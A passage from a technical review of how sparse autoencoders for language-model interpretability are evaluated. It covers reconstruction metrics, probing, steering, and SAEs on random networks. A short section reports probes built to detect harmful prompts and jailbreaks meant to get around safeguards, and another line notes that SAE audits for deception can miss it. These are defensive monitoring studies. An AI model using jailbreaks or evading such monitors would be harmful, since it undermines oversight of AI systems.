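Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare SAEs with each other. They trained more than 200 SAEs on activations from the middle layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They covered seven designs, including the TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs from the artificial tests. The other three were the original ReLU design; Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly; and p-annealing, which gradually makes the sparsity penalty more like a count of active latents.

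One of the eight metrics, loss recovered, measures reconstruction by its effect on the language model:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's loss when it predicts the next token normally, $H^*$ is its loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these losses are 2, 2.4 and 10, the score is 7.6/8 = 0.95.

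The other seven metrics measure whether the latents are understandable, separate and useful:

- For sparse probing, researchers find the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a known concept, such as positive sentiment. They then train a classifier on that latent alone, or on the best two or five.
- The feature absorption metric extends the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.
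- For automated interpretability, a language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it. The model then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to use gender. Researchers set a few gender-related latents, usually 20, to zero. The score is high if the classifier then recognises professions more accurately.
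- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies the same idea to several classes. Zeroing the latents for one class should damage the classifier for that class and leave the others alone.
- RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact without changing related ones. For example, they copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.
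- The unlearning metric tests whether researchers can remove dangerous biological knowledge. They set latents that fire mostly on biology texts to negative values, then check that the model does worse on questions about that knowledge and no worse on other subjects.

### How the rankings differ

Whether better reconstruction goes with better task results depends on why one SAE reconstructs better than another. These are the main patterns that Karvonen and colleagues found on Gemma-2-2B:

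| Change | Reconstruction | What improves | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ReLU to any other design | Better | Absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL | Single-latent probing, in wide SAEs with L0 above 200 |
| From BatchTopK to Matryoshka, L0 of 40 to 200 | Slightly worse | Absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, sparse probing | No consistent loss on the other task metrics |
| From 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most designs | Better | Automated interpretability | Absorption, SCR |
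| From low to high L0 | Better | Absorption, TPP, RAVEL | Interpretability, often |

Reconstruction identifies the ReLU design as the weakest. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. ReLU was also the worst on four task metrics. But the ranking is less useful for choosing among the better designs. Gated SAEs reconstructed better than p-annealing SAEs but consistently had more absorption.

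Matryoshka is the clearest exception. It ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction at low L0 but first on five of the eight metrics in the usual L0 range. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that hierarchical designs like this one have a 30–40% advantage on absorption and SCR. A researcher who chose by reconstruction alone would have picked BatchTopK instead.

The design of Matryoshka SAEs explains both results. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that include the small one. Suppose the smallest set has a latent for a parent feature $f_1$ but none for its child $f_2$, and the input is $f_1 + f_2$. If the parent latent fires, the small set reconstructs $f_1$ and has a squared error of 1. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent feature, the parent latent does not fire and the small set reconstructs nothing,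 so the error is 2. The loss is therefore lower when the parent latent stays active. However, having to reconstruct with the smaller sets also prevents the latents from specializing entirely in minimizing the full set's error.

This also makes Matryoshka's poor recovery of the 3,200 artificial features less surprising. Those features were independent, so the nested sets had no parent and child features to separate. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model may not represent professions and demographics well enough for the test to work, but the advantage could also be specific to some models.

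Larger dictionaries reconstructed better and had latents that were easier to describe, but most designs became worse at isolating a concept in a few latents. Karvonen and colleagues still found this decline in designs other than Matryoshka when they varied the number of latents they set to zero, which suggests that it doesn't occur only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept into narrower ones. A concept that has one latent in a small SAE may have ten in a large one, and removing it means finding all of them. Matryoshka generally improved on SCR as it grew, perhaps because its small sets preserve the broader latents.

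Reconstruction and RAVEL scores both rise with L0, so pooling SAEs with different L0 values would make reconstruction look like a good predictor of RAVEL scores even if it predicted nothing at a fixed L0. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at L0 values above 400, while sparse probing and SCR scores were often highest at moderate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and recommend comparing SAE designs over a range of L0 values.

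Comparing older and newer SAE designs is another way to test the proxy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 16 latents from each of eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and tested the classifiers on 113 datasets. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread in the data. In a blog post about the research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for the tasks that matter. But the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. Karvonen and colleagues also found that sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range, which makes differences between designs hard to detect.

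Absorption can also stay nearly the same when reconstruction gets worse. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set a quarter of the weights in Gemma-2-2B SAEs to zero. Explained variance typically fell by 2% to 5%, while absorption scores changed very little.

### Whitening the activations

All these comparisons involve SAEs that differ in design, size or sparsity. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) kept the design and training settings the same and changed only how the activations were prepared. Whitening rotates the activations so that their components are uncorrelated, then rescales each component to have the same variance. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, whitening divides the first component by 10 and leaves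 the second unchanged. The SAE learns from the whitened activations, and its output is converted back to the original scale before the reconstruction error is measured.

Sarawatula and Klindt motivate this with a two-dimensional simulation. They mixed two sparse sources, tried every pair of directions for reading them back, and recorded how sparse each result was and how well it matched the sources. The sparsest readings largely coincided with the most accurate ones when whitening was used, but not otherwise.

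For the main experiment, they trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Their settings make 20 pairs of SAEs, each with and without whitening. The averages were:

| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
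| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Both reconstruction scores fell for both designs, while sparse probing rose by about 0.055. SCR and TPP rose significantly only for ReLU. The TPP increase was as large as 372% because the starting score was close to zero, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still did worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on both SCR and TPP.

The ReLU results are also harder to interpret. Each ReLU pair used the same sparsity penalty, which doesn't guarantee the same L0, and whitening changes the scale of the activations to which the penalty applies. Since SCR and TPP depend on L0, some of the gains may come from a different number of active latents. The TopK results are cleaner evidence because TopK fixes L0. In those results, whitening lowered explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794 but raised the sparse probing score from 0.754 to 0.809. If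 sparse probing is a reliable measure of usefulness, explained variance was a misleading proxy for it here, with size and sparsity held fixed.

### SAE probes and ordinary probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used probes to test whether SAEs improve on simpler methods. They trained the probes to answer yes/no questions on 113 datasets, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. They reasoned that a probe built on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, especially when the training data are poor.

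The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Kantamneni and colleagues took the model's activation at the last token of each text and selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on these latents. The competing methods used the original activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbors, decision trees and small neural networks.

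Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result would give SAEs an unfair advantage. To avoid this, the researchers imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data:

1. For each dataset, choose the ordinary method with the best score on validation data and record its score on the test data.
2. Add SAE probes to the options and choose again by validation score.
3. Compare the two test scores.

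With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding an option can make results worse because the procedure may choose a method that did well on the validation data by luck.

The researchers then made the task harder by reducing the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or giving up to half the training examples the wrong label. On average, SAE probes brought no improvement in any of these conditions. When testing wrong labels, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression because the validation labels were also unreliable. The core results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

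On eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French texts, where it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limitation.

An earlier Anthropic experiment found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. It used one dataset and combined information from every token by taking each latent's highest value in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 datasets. The share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% with only the last token to 19.6% with all tokens, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%.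 *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

An SAE could have the right features and still fail to beat ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over a linear classifier. The classifier can already combine all the information in an activation, while a probe on SAE latents loses whatever the SAE leaves out. They therefore describe probing as a proxy for usefulness too, though a better one than reconstruction.

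### Harmful prompts and new jailbreaks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a safety task. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, with the aim that the probes would also work on prompts unlike the training data. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the post, such prompts included new jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The team had expected a probe on a few SAE latents to depend less on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

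SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes. The linear probes were nearly perfect, according to the notes, so the task left little room for SAE probes to do better. Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes work very well and take little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes so that its answers include a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The usual method adds a direction $w$ to each activation $h$:

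$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For an SAE, $w$ is the decoder direction of one latent. A very simple alternative is difference-in-means, which takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't.

The concepts came from descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues selected 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Another language model generated texts expressing each concept. The supervised methods used 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

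To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. With ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$, the overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2.

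| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent selected with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent selected by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns a single direction for both jobs. LoRA is a common way of retraining a model by adding a small number of weights. Prompting means instructing the model to include the concept or, for detection, having another language model rate whether the concept is present.

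SAEs score poorly at detection largely because the wrong latent is chosen. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to find the best latent for each concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. They note that the automatic descriptions of latents tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914, so the test doesn't require much knowledge of what happens inside the model.

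Choosing better detectors didn't improve steering, where the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. The contrast is more extreme for linear probes, which are excellent at detection but very poor at steering. A direction can indicate that a concept is present without making the model write about it. Even without considering reconstruction, success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another.

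The SAEs' poor results don't seem to be explained by a mismatch between the models they were trained on and the models tested. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were trained on the base model, while Wu and colleagues tested the version trained to follow instructions. But on Gemma-2-9B, which didn't have this mismatch, the SAEs were worse at detection and no better overall at steering.

### Choosing and labeling latents for steering

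Several researchers have replied that SAEs can steer well if people choose the right latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov made this argument in 2025 and proposed an output score for estimating how well a latent will steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use their score in a direct reply to AxBench, which also replaces the automatic descriptions with labels based on human tags:

1. Collect posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, with the tags that users gave them.
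2. For each latent, measure the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, and test how well this predicts each tag.
3. Discard tags that appear on too few posts and latents with a poor output score.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the selected latents and scored the results with AxBench's rating system. On several forums, steering did about as well as the LoRA results in AxBench, but it still did worse than prompting. Steering with 100 randomly chosen latents and their original descriptions worked about as poorly as Wu and colleagues had found. This supports the view that much of the difference came from how the latents were chosen and labeled.

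The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE scores come from tags selected for having a well-matched latent. A direct test would train LoRA on the same tags. Prompting also did better on the new tags, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to understand and write about than many of the automatic descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that easier concepts can't fully explain the SAEs' improvement, because SAEs came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, which they had not done with the original descriptions.

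They also adjusted the steering strength separately for each latent, and they describe AxBench as using a single strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues say AxBench selected a strength for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the gain. Removing the output score from the selection process also made only a modest difference. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from matching latents to human tags.

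The reply does not rescue reconstruction as a predictor of steering. Jørgensen and Hansen steer by setting latent $j$ to a value $\alpha$, decoding the result and adding back the original reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the new activation is

$$\hat{x} + (\alpha - z_j)d_j + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (\alpha - z_j)d_j.$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so steering depends on the latent's direction $d_j$ and, to a lesser extent, its current value $z_j$. Two SAEs with the same direction for "baseball" could steer almost equally well even if one reconstructed everything else badly. AxBench adds the direction straight to the activation, so its calculation doesn't use the reconstruction.

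The evidence on whether sparsity predicts usefulness is also mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Xu Wang and colleagues, which found that SAEs with more interpretable latents tended to be somewhat better for steering, most clearly in very sparse JumpReLU SAEs. In Jørgensen and Hansen's own experiments, SAEs with an L0 of about 10 steered about as well as less sparse ones.

Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering, even with good latents, as controlled damage to the model, and they don't expect it to replace prompting in products. They consider it more useful for checking labels. If setting a latent to a high value makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" describes the latent's effect on the model and not just a pattern in the texts used to label it.

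### Discovering unknown concepts

Another defense is that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In the experiments by Kantamneni et al., Smith et al. and Wu et al., researchers named a concept in advance and had labeled examples of it. Ordinary probes and difference-in-means need such examples, and prompting needs at least a name for the concept. An SAE needs neither, so it might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Wu et al. acknowledge this difference but add that supervised methods need fewer resources and are easy to extend to new concepts.

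Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples of such discoveries, both of faults in datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-generated texts, one latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe could therefore succeed at this task without learning anything about AI writing.

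The other example was CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels. When the researchers read the mismatched sentences, many labels looked wrong. The verdicts of a panel of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

In both cases, ordinary logistic regression could have led to the same discovery. Its disagreements with the CoLA labels also pointed to mislabeled sentences, and when the researchers ran the AI-text classifier on 2.8 million other tokens, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they ran these checks only after they already knew from the SAE what to look for, so they might not have found the faults without it. The SAE was also more convenient, because descriptions of its latents already existed.

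The CoLA latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences where the panel disagreed with the original labels. However, the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the rest.

These examples are a weak test of discovery because both datasets came with labels that an ordinary probe could use. SAEs should have a greater advantage when there are no labels. Kantamneni and colleagues mention that SAEs may also help by splitting a difference into several features, whereas an ordinary probe yields one overall direction.

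Some evidence suggests that SAEs help with practical tasks beyond detection and steering. Kantamneni and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model that predicts human preferences, and stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Each study examined a single case, and the strength of the baselines varied. They also cite negative results outside probing and steering, on removing knowledge about bioweapons and on separating facts about geography. None of the negative results comes from a test of open-ended discovery.

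When an SAE is used to discover concepts, it can miss rare ones with little effect on its reconstruction score, as in the artificial tests. Jørgensen and Hansen warn that an SAE's list of features is not guaranteed to be complete, and cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. If an auditor searches an SAE for a deception latent and finds none, the model may still represent deception in a way that the SAE didn't capture.

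## Sparse autoencoder scores on random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. This should lower an SAE's scores if they reflect what the language model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues left the language models unchanged and froze parts of the SAEs at random values, which should lower the scores if they reflect what the SAE has learned. Several scores fell surprisingly little in both studies, but for different reasons.

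### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap and colleagues used five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Their TopK SAEs had 64 latents for every entry in the activation, with 32 active at a time. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- The trained model.
- A re-randomized model, including the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. Every weight matrix contains random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
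- A re-randomized model that keeps the trained embeddings, along with the final weights that turn activations into predictions.
- The "step 0" model, with the random weights that Pythia had before training.
- A control with trained weights, in which fresh random noise replaces the embedding each time a token occurs. The word "papers" enters this model as a different list of numbers every time.

To compute the automated interpretability score, they sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. In a test called fuzzing, the same model then read texts with some tokens highlighted and used each latent's description to judge whether the latent fired on those tokens. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

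The trained and random models had similar scores, while the control was near chance. Heap and colleagues also report scores for 16 individual latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. The average AUROC is 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for each of the two re-randomized models and 0.49 for the control. This sample is too small to establish which of the first three models scores best.

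The reconstruction scores of trained and random models were also closer to each other than to those of the control, which often had a much lower explained variance. One reconstruction score, loss recovered, is meaningless for a random model because the model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations with the reconstructions makes little difference.

The re-randomized models resembled the trained model more than the step 0 model did, especially in the total size of the latents' activations. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because re-randomization preserves the scale of the trained weights. The re-randomized models therefore retain some effects of training, but the latents of the step 0 model, which had no training, were also easy to describe.

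The results held with ten times as much SAE training data on two of the models, and with several dictionary sizes. On Pythia-1B, the researchers also tried a tiny SAE with only two latents per activation entry and four active at a time. Its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse, but its automated interpretability score was about the same. The score therefore failed to detect a badly limited SAE, as well as a random language model.

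### Why random weights preserve structure in text

A random model doesn't scramble its input beyond recognition. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of a few directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, with strengths $z$ and some noise $\epsilon$. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = W(Dz + \epsilon) = (WD)z + W\epsilon.$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the strengths $z$ are the same. If $x$ was $3d_1 + 2d_5$, it is now $3Wd_1 + 2Wd_5$. An SAE can learn the new directions, and its latents can fire on the same inputs as before.

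Text provides such structure because the same token always has the same embedding, even when the embedding is random. Every occurrence of "papers" enters the model as the same list of numbers, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. The control removes this regularity, which explains why its latents are almost impossible to describe.

Real models also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested whether a small random network with a ReLU preserves the structure. They generated data from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared SAEs trained on the data before and after it passed through the network. As a control, they did the same with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

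Before the inputs passed through the random network, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the structured data than the noise. Afterward, the difference was much smaller, because the network had made even the noise easier to represent sparsely. Word vectors trained separately on large amounts of text also became easier to represent after passing through a random network. Random networks may therefore add apparent sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

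Added sparsity alone probably doesn't explain the automated interpretability scores, because a latent can fire rarely without firing on anything that a person or language model could describe. The activations also have to retain information about the text for the latents to be describable.

### Token entropy and abstractness

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents of trained and random models were equally easy to describe but different in kind. To test this, they took the texts that activate a latent most strongly, added up its activation on each token in the vocabulary and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on only one token and higher if its activation is spread over many. They used entropy as a rough measure of abstractness, since a latent for a general idea should respond to many different words.

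In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models it stayed low. The example latents from Pythia-6.9B show the same pattern when averaged over the earlier and later layers:

| Version | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
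| Re-randomized, random embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, the trained model's latents score lower on automated interpretability than the random models' latents. A latent from layer 28 of a re-randomized model fires only on the ampersand and has a perfect score of 1.00. A latent from layer 20 of the trained model responds to parts of celebrities' names, such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and scores 0.90. A researcher choosing by score would pick the ampersand latent, though the name latent is probably more informative about what the model learned.

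A latent that fires on arbitrary tokens also has high entropy, so entropy alone does not measure abstractness. This is why the trained model and the control have the same average entropy in the later layers. Entropy is more informative when combined with the interpretability score. When Heap and colleagues plotted the two against each other, only the trained model had latents that were high on both.

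### Replies about single-token latents

When the 2025 version appeared, other interpretability researchers replied that the results were valid but partly due to the explanation pipeline. A latent that fires on one token is the easiest to describe, and the language model can test the description just by looking for that token. When scores are averaged over latents, "fires on *papers*" counts as much as a description of a complicated idea. The entropy results support this reply.

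Anthropic researchers had already made the basic comparison in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents. Other latents, which they could not sensibly describe, fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as code. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the tokens alone provide. Heap and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger models, many layers and several kinds of random weights.

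The pipeline may also have a more basic fault, in that a high score evidently doesn't guarantee that a description fits a latent's strongest examples. One latent in a re-randomized Pythia-6.9B fired on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez", but its automatic description was about polite expressions of gratitude and scored 0.95. Another fired on the end of "haunted" and "undaunted", but its description was about the token "ol" and scored 0.93. The descriptions may fit other texts that Heap and colleagues don't print.

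Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose scoring latents without describing them. They show a person or a language model four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and ask which is the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 105 latents from a small trained model, people were right 64% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for individual latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores.

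With intruder detection, a latent's score does not depend on the quality of its description. Paulo and Belrose did not test whether the method separates trained from random models, but it probably would not. If the word "papers" is highlighted in four texts and an unrelated word in the fifth, the intruder is obvious. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with scores from people looking for intruders, so the two methods mostly agree about which latents are interpretable.

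Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if people can tell when it fires. By that definition, many latents of a random model are interpretable, and their high scores are correct. The scores are not evidence that the model learned something, however, because a model can produce such latents just by passing on which token it received.

Heap and colleagues moved toward this narrower conclusion. The original title suggested that SAEs can interpret random models, and the 2025 text suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the 2026 ICLR version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they limit the finding to "many settings" and state that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

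### Three partly random SAEs

A random language model can't show how much an SAE gains from its own training, because Heap and colleagues' SAEs were all trained normally. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with activations from the trained models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder learns when to use them.
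- In the frozen encoder SAE, the encoder weights stay random. The SAE learns only how high each latent's threshold should be and what the latent adds to the reconstruction.
- In the soft-frozen decoder SAE, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The abstract says that these baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. For JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, explained variance was 0.85 for the fully trained SAE, 0.79 for the soft-frozen one, 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. These are the averages over three random seeds, including the scores for sparse probing and for RAVEL, the fact-editing test:

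| JumpReLU SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

The fully frozen baselines leave about 40% of the variance unexplained in reconstruction, compared with 15% for the trained SAE. They come closer on probing, where the frozen decoder SAE scores only 0.01 below the trained SAE with one latent. Only the soft-frozen SAE comes close to the trained SAE on both reconstruction and RAVEL.

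The abstract uses different baselines for different metrics, which makes the match look better than it is for any one baseline. For BatchTopK SAEs, its probing comparison (0.69 against 0.72) uses the frozen decoder, while its RAVEL comparison (0.73 against 0.72) uses the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen decoder SAE scored only 0.55 on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.66 on probing.

In the automated interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE and tested each description on 100 texts. The BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 when soft-frozen, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.70. Some high-scoring baseline latents had abstract descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. These latents differ from the single-token latents in random models, probably because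 Gemma-2-2B had learned abstract distinctions and its activations contained them.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20. With only three seeds per SAE, the tests could easily miss real differences, so the nonsignificant results don't show that the scores were equal.

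### How random the soft-frozen SAE is

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting direction, but it leaves a good deal of room for learning. Let $s$ be the starting direction, with length 1. At the limit, the learned direction is

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $s$. The coefficient must be 0.6 because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The rule places no restriction on where $u$ points. If a feature $f$ is perpendicular to $s$, training can set $u = f$, and the latent's cosine similarity with the feature becomes

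$$d \cdot f = 0.8 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6.$$

Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. Rising from there to 0.6 is a large change. The SAE can do slightly better by using the latent that starts closest to the feature. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest would have a similarity of about 0.09, which training could raise to

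$$0.8 \times 0.09 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.09^2} \approx 0.67.$$

That is close to the 0.71 of an even mixture of two features.

Korznikov and colleagues argue instead that soft-frozen latents are extremely unlikely to align with real features. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This shows that no latent is likely to point exactly at the feature, but a latent can still point largely toward it and easily reach a similarity of 0.6.

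The researchers chose the limit after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions had moved little. The researchers take this as a sign of "lazy training", in which a network improves through very small changes to its random starting weights. But by 10% of training, the similarities were concentrated near 0.8, which corresponds to a turn of about 37 degrees and is not a very small change.

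However, the arithmetic doesn't mean that soft-frozen latents are nearly as good as correct ones. A single latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature can account for only $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the feature's squared length, and the rest of the latent's direction is mostly random. To explain 79% of the variance, the SAE must therefore combine latents so that their random parts partly cancel or happen to be useful.

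Tightening the limit shows how much the freedom to learn matters. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs, where a minimum similarity of 1 means a fully frozen decoder with evenly distributed random directions:

| Minimum similarity with start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
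| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and RAVEL scores fall only slightly as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, which supports their view that good scores on these metrics require little learning in the decoder. But allowing a learned component of just 0.31 raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69, and RAVEL from 0.56 to 0.68. Because this small learned component contributes much of the performance, the soft-frozen SAE's success can't be attributed to random directions.

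### What the fully frozen SAEs show

An explained variance of 0.43 from random directions may seem high, but a large dictionary can achieve it without containing any features. For an activation that points in a random direction, take the 160 dictionary directions most similar to it out of 73,728. Their squared cosine similarities add up to about $q = 0.69$. If each direction is weighted in proportion to its similarity, the best reconstruction captures

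$$\frac{q}{1+q} = \frac{0.69}{1.69} \approx 0.41$$

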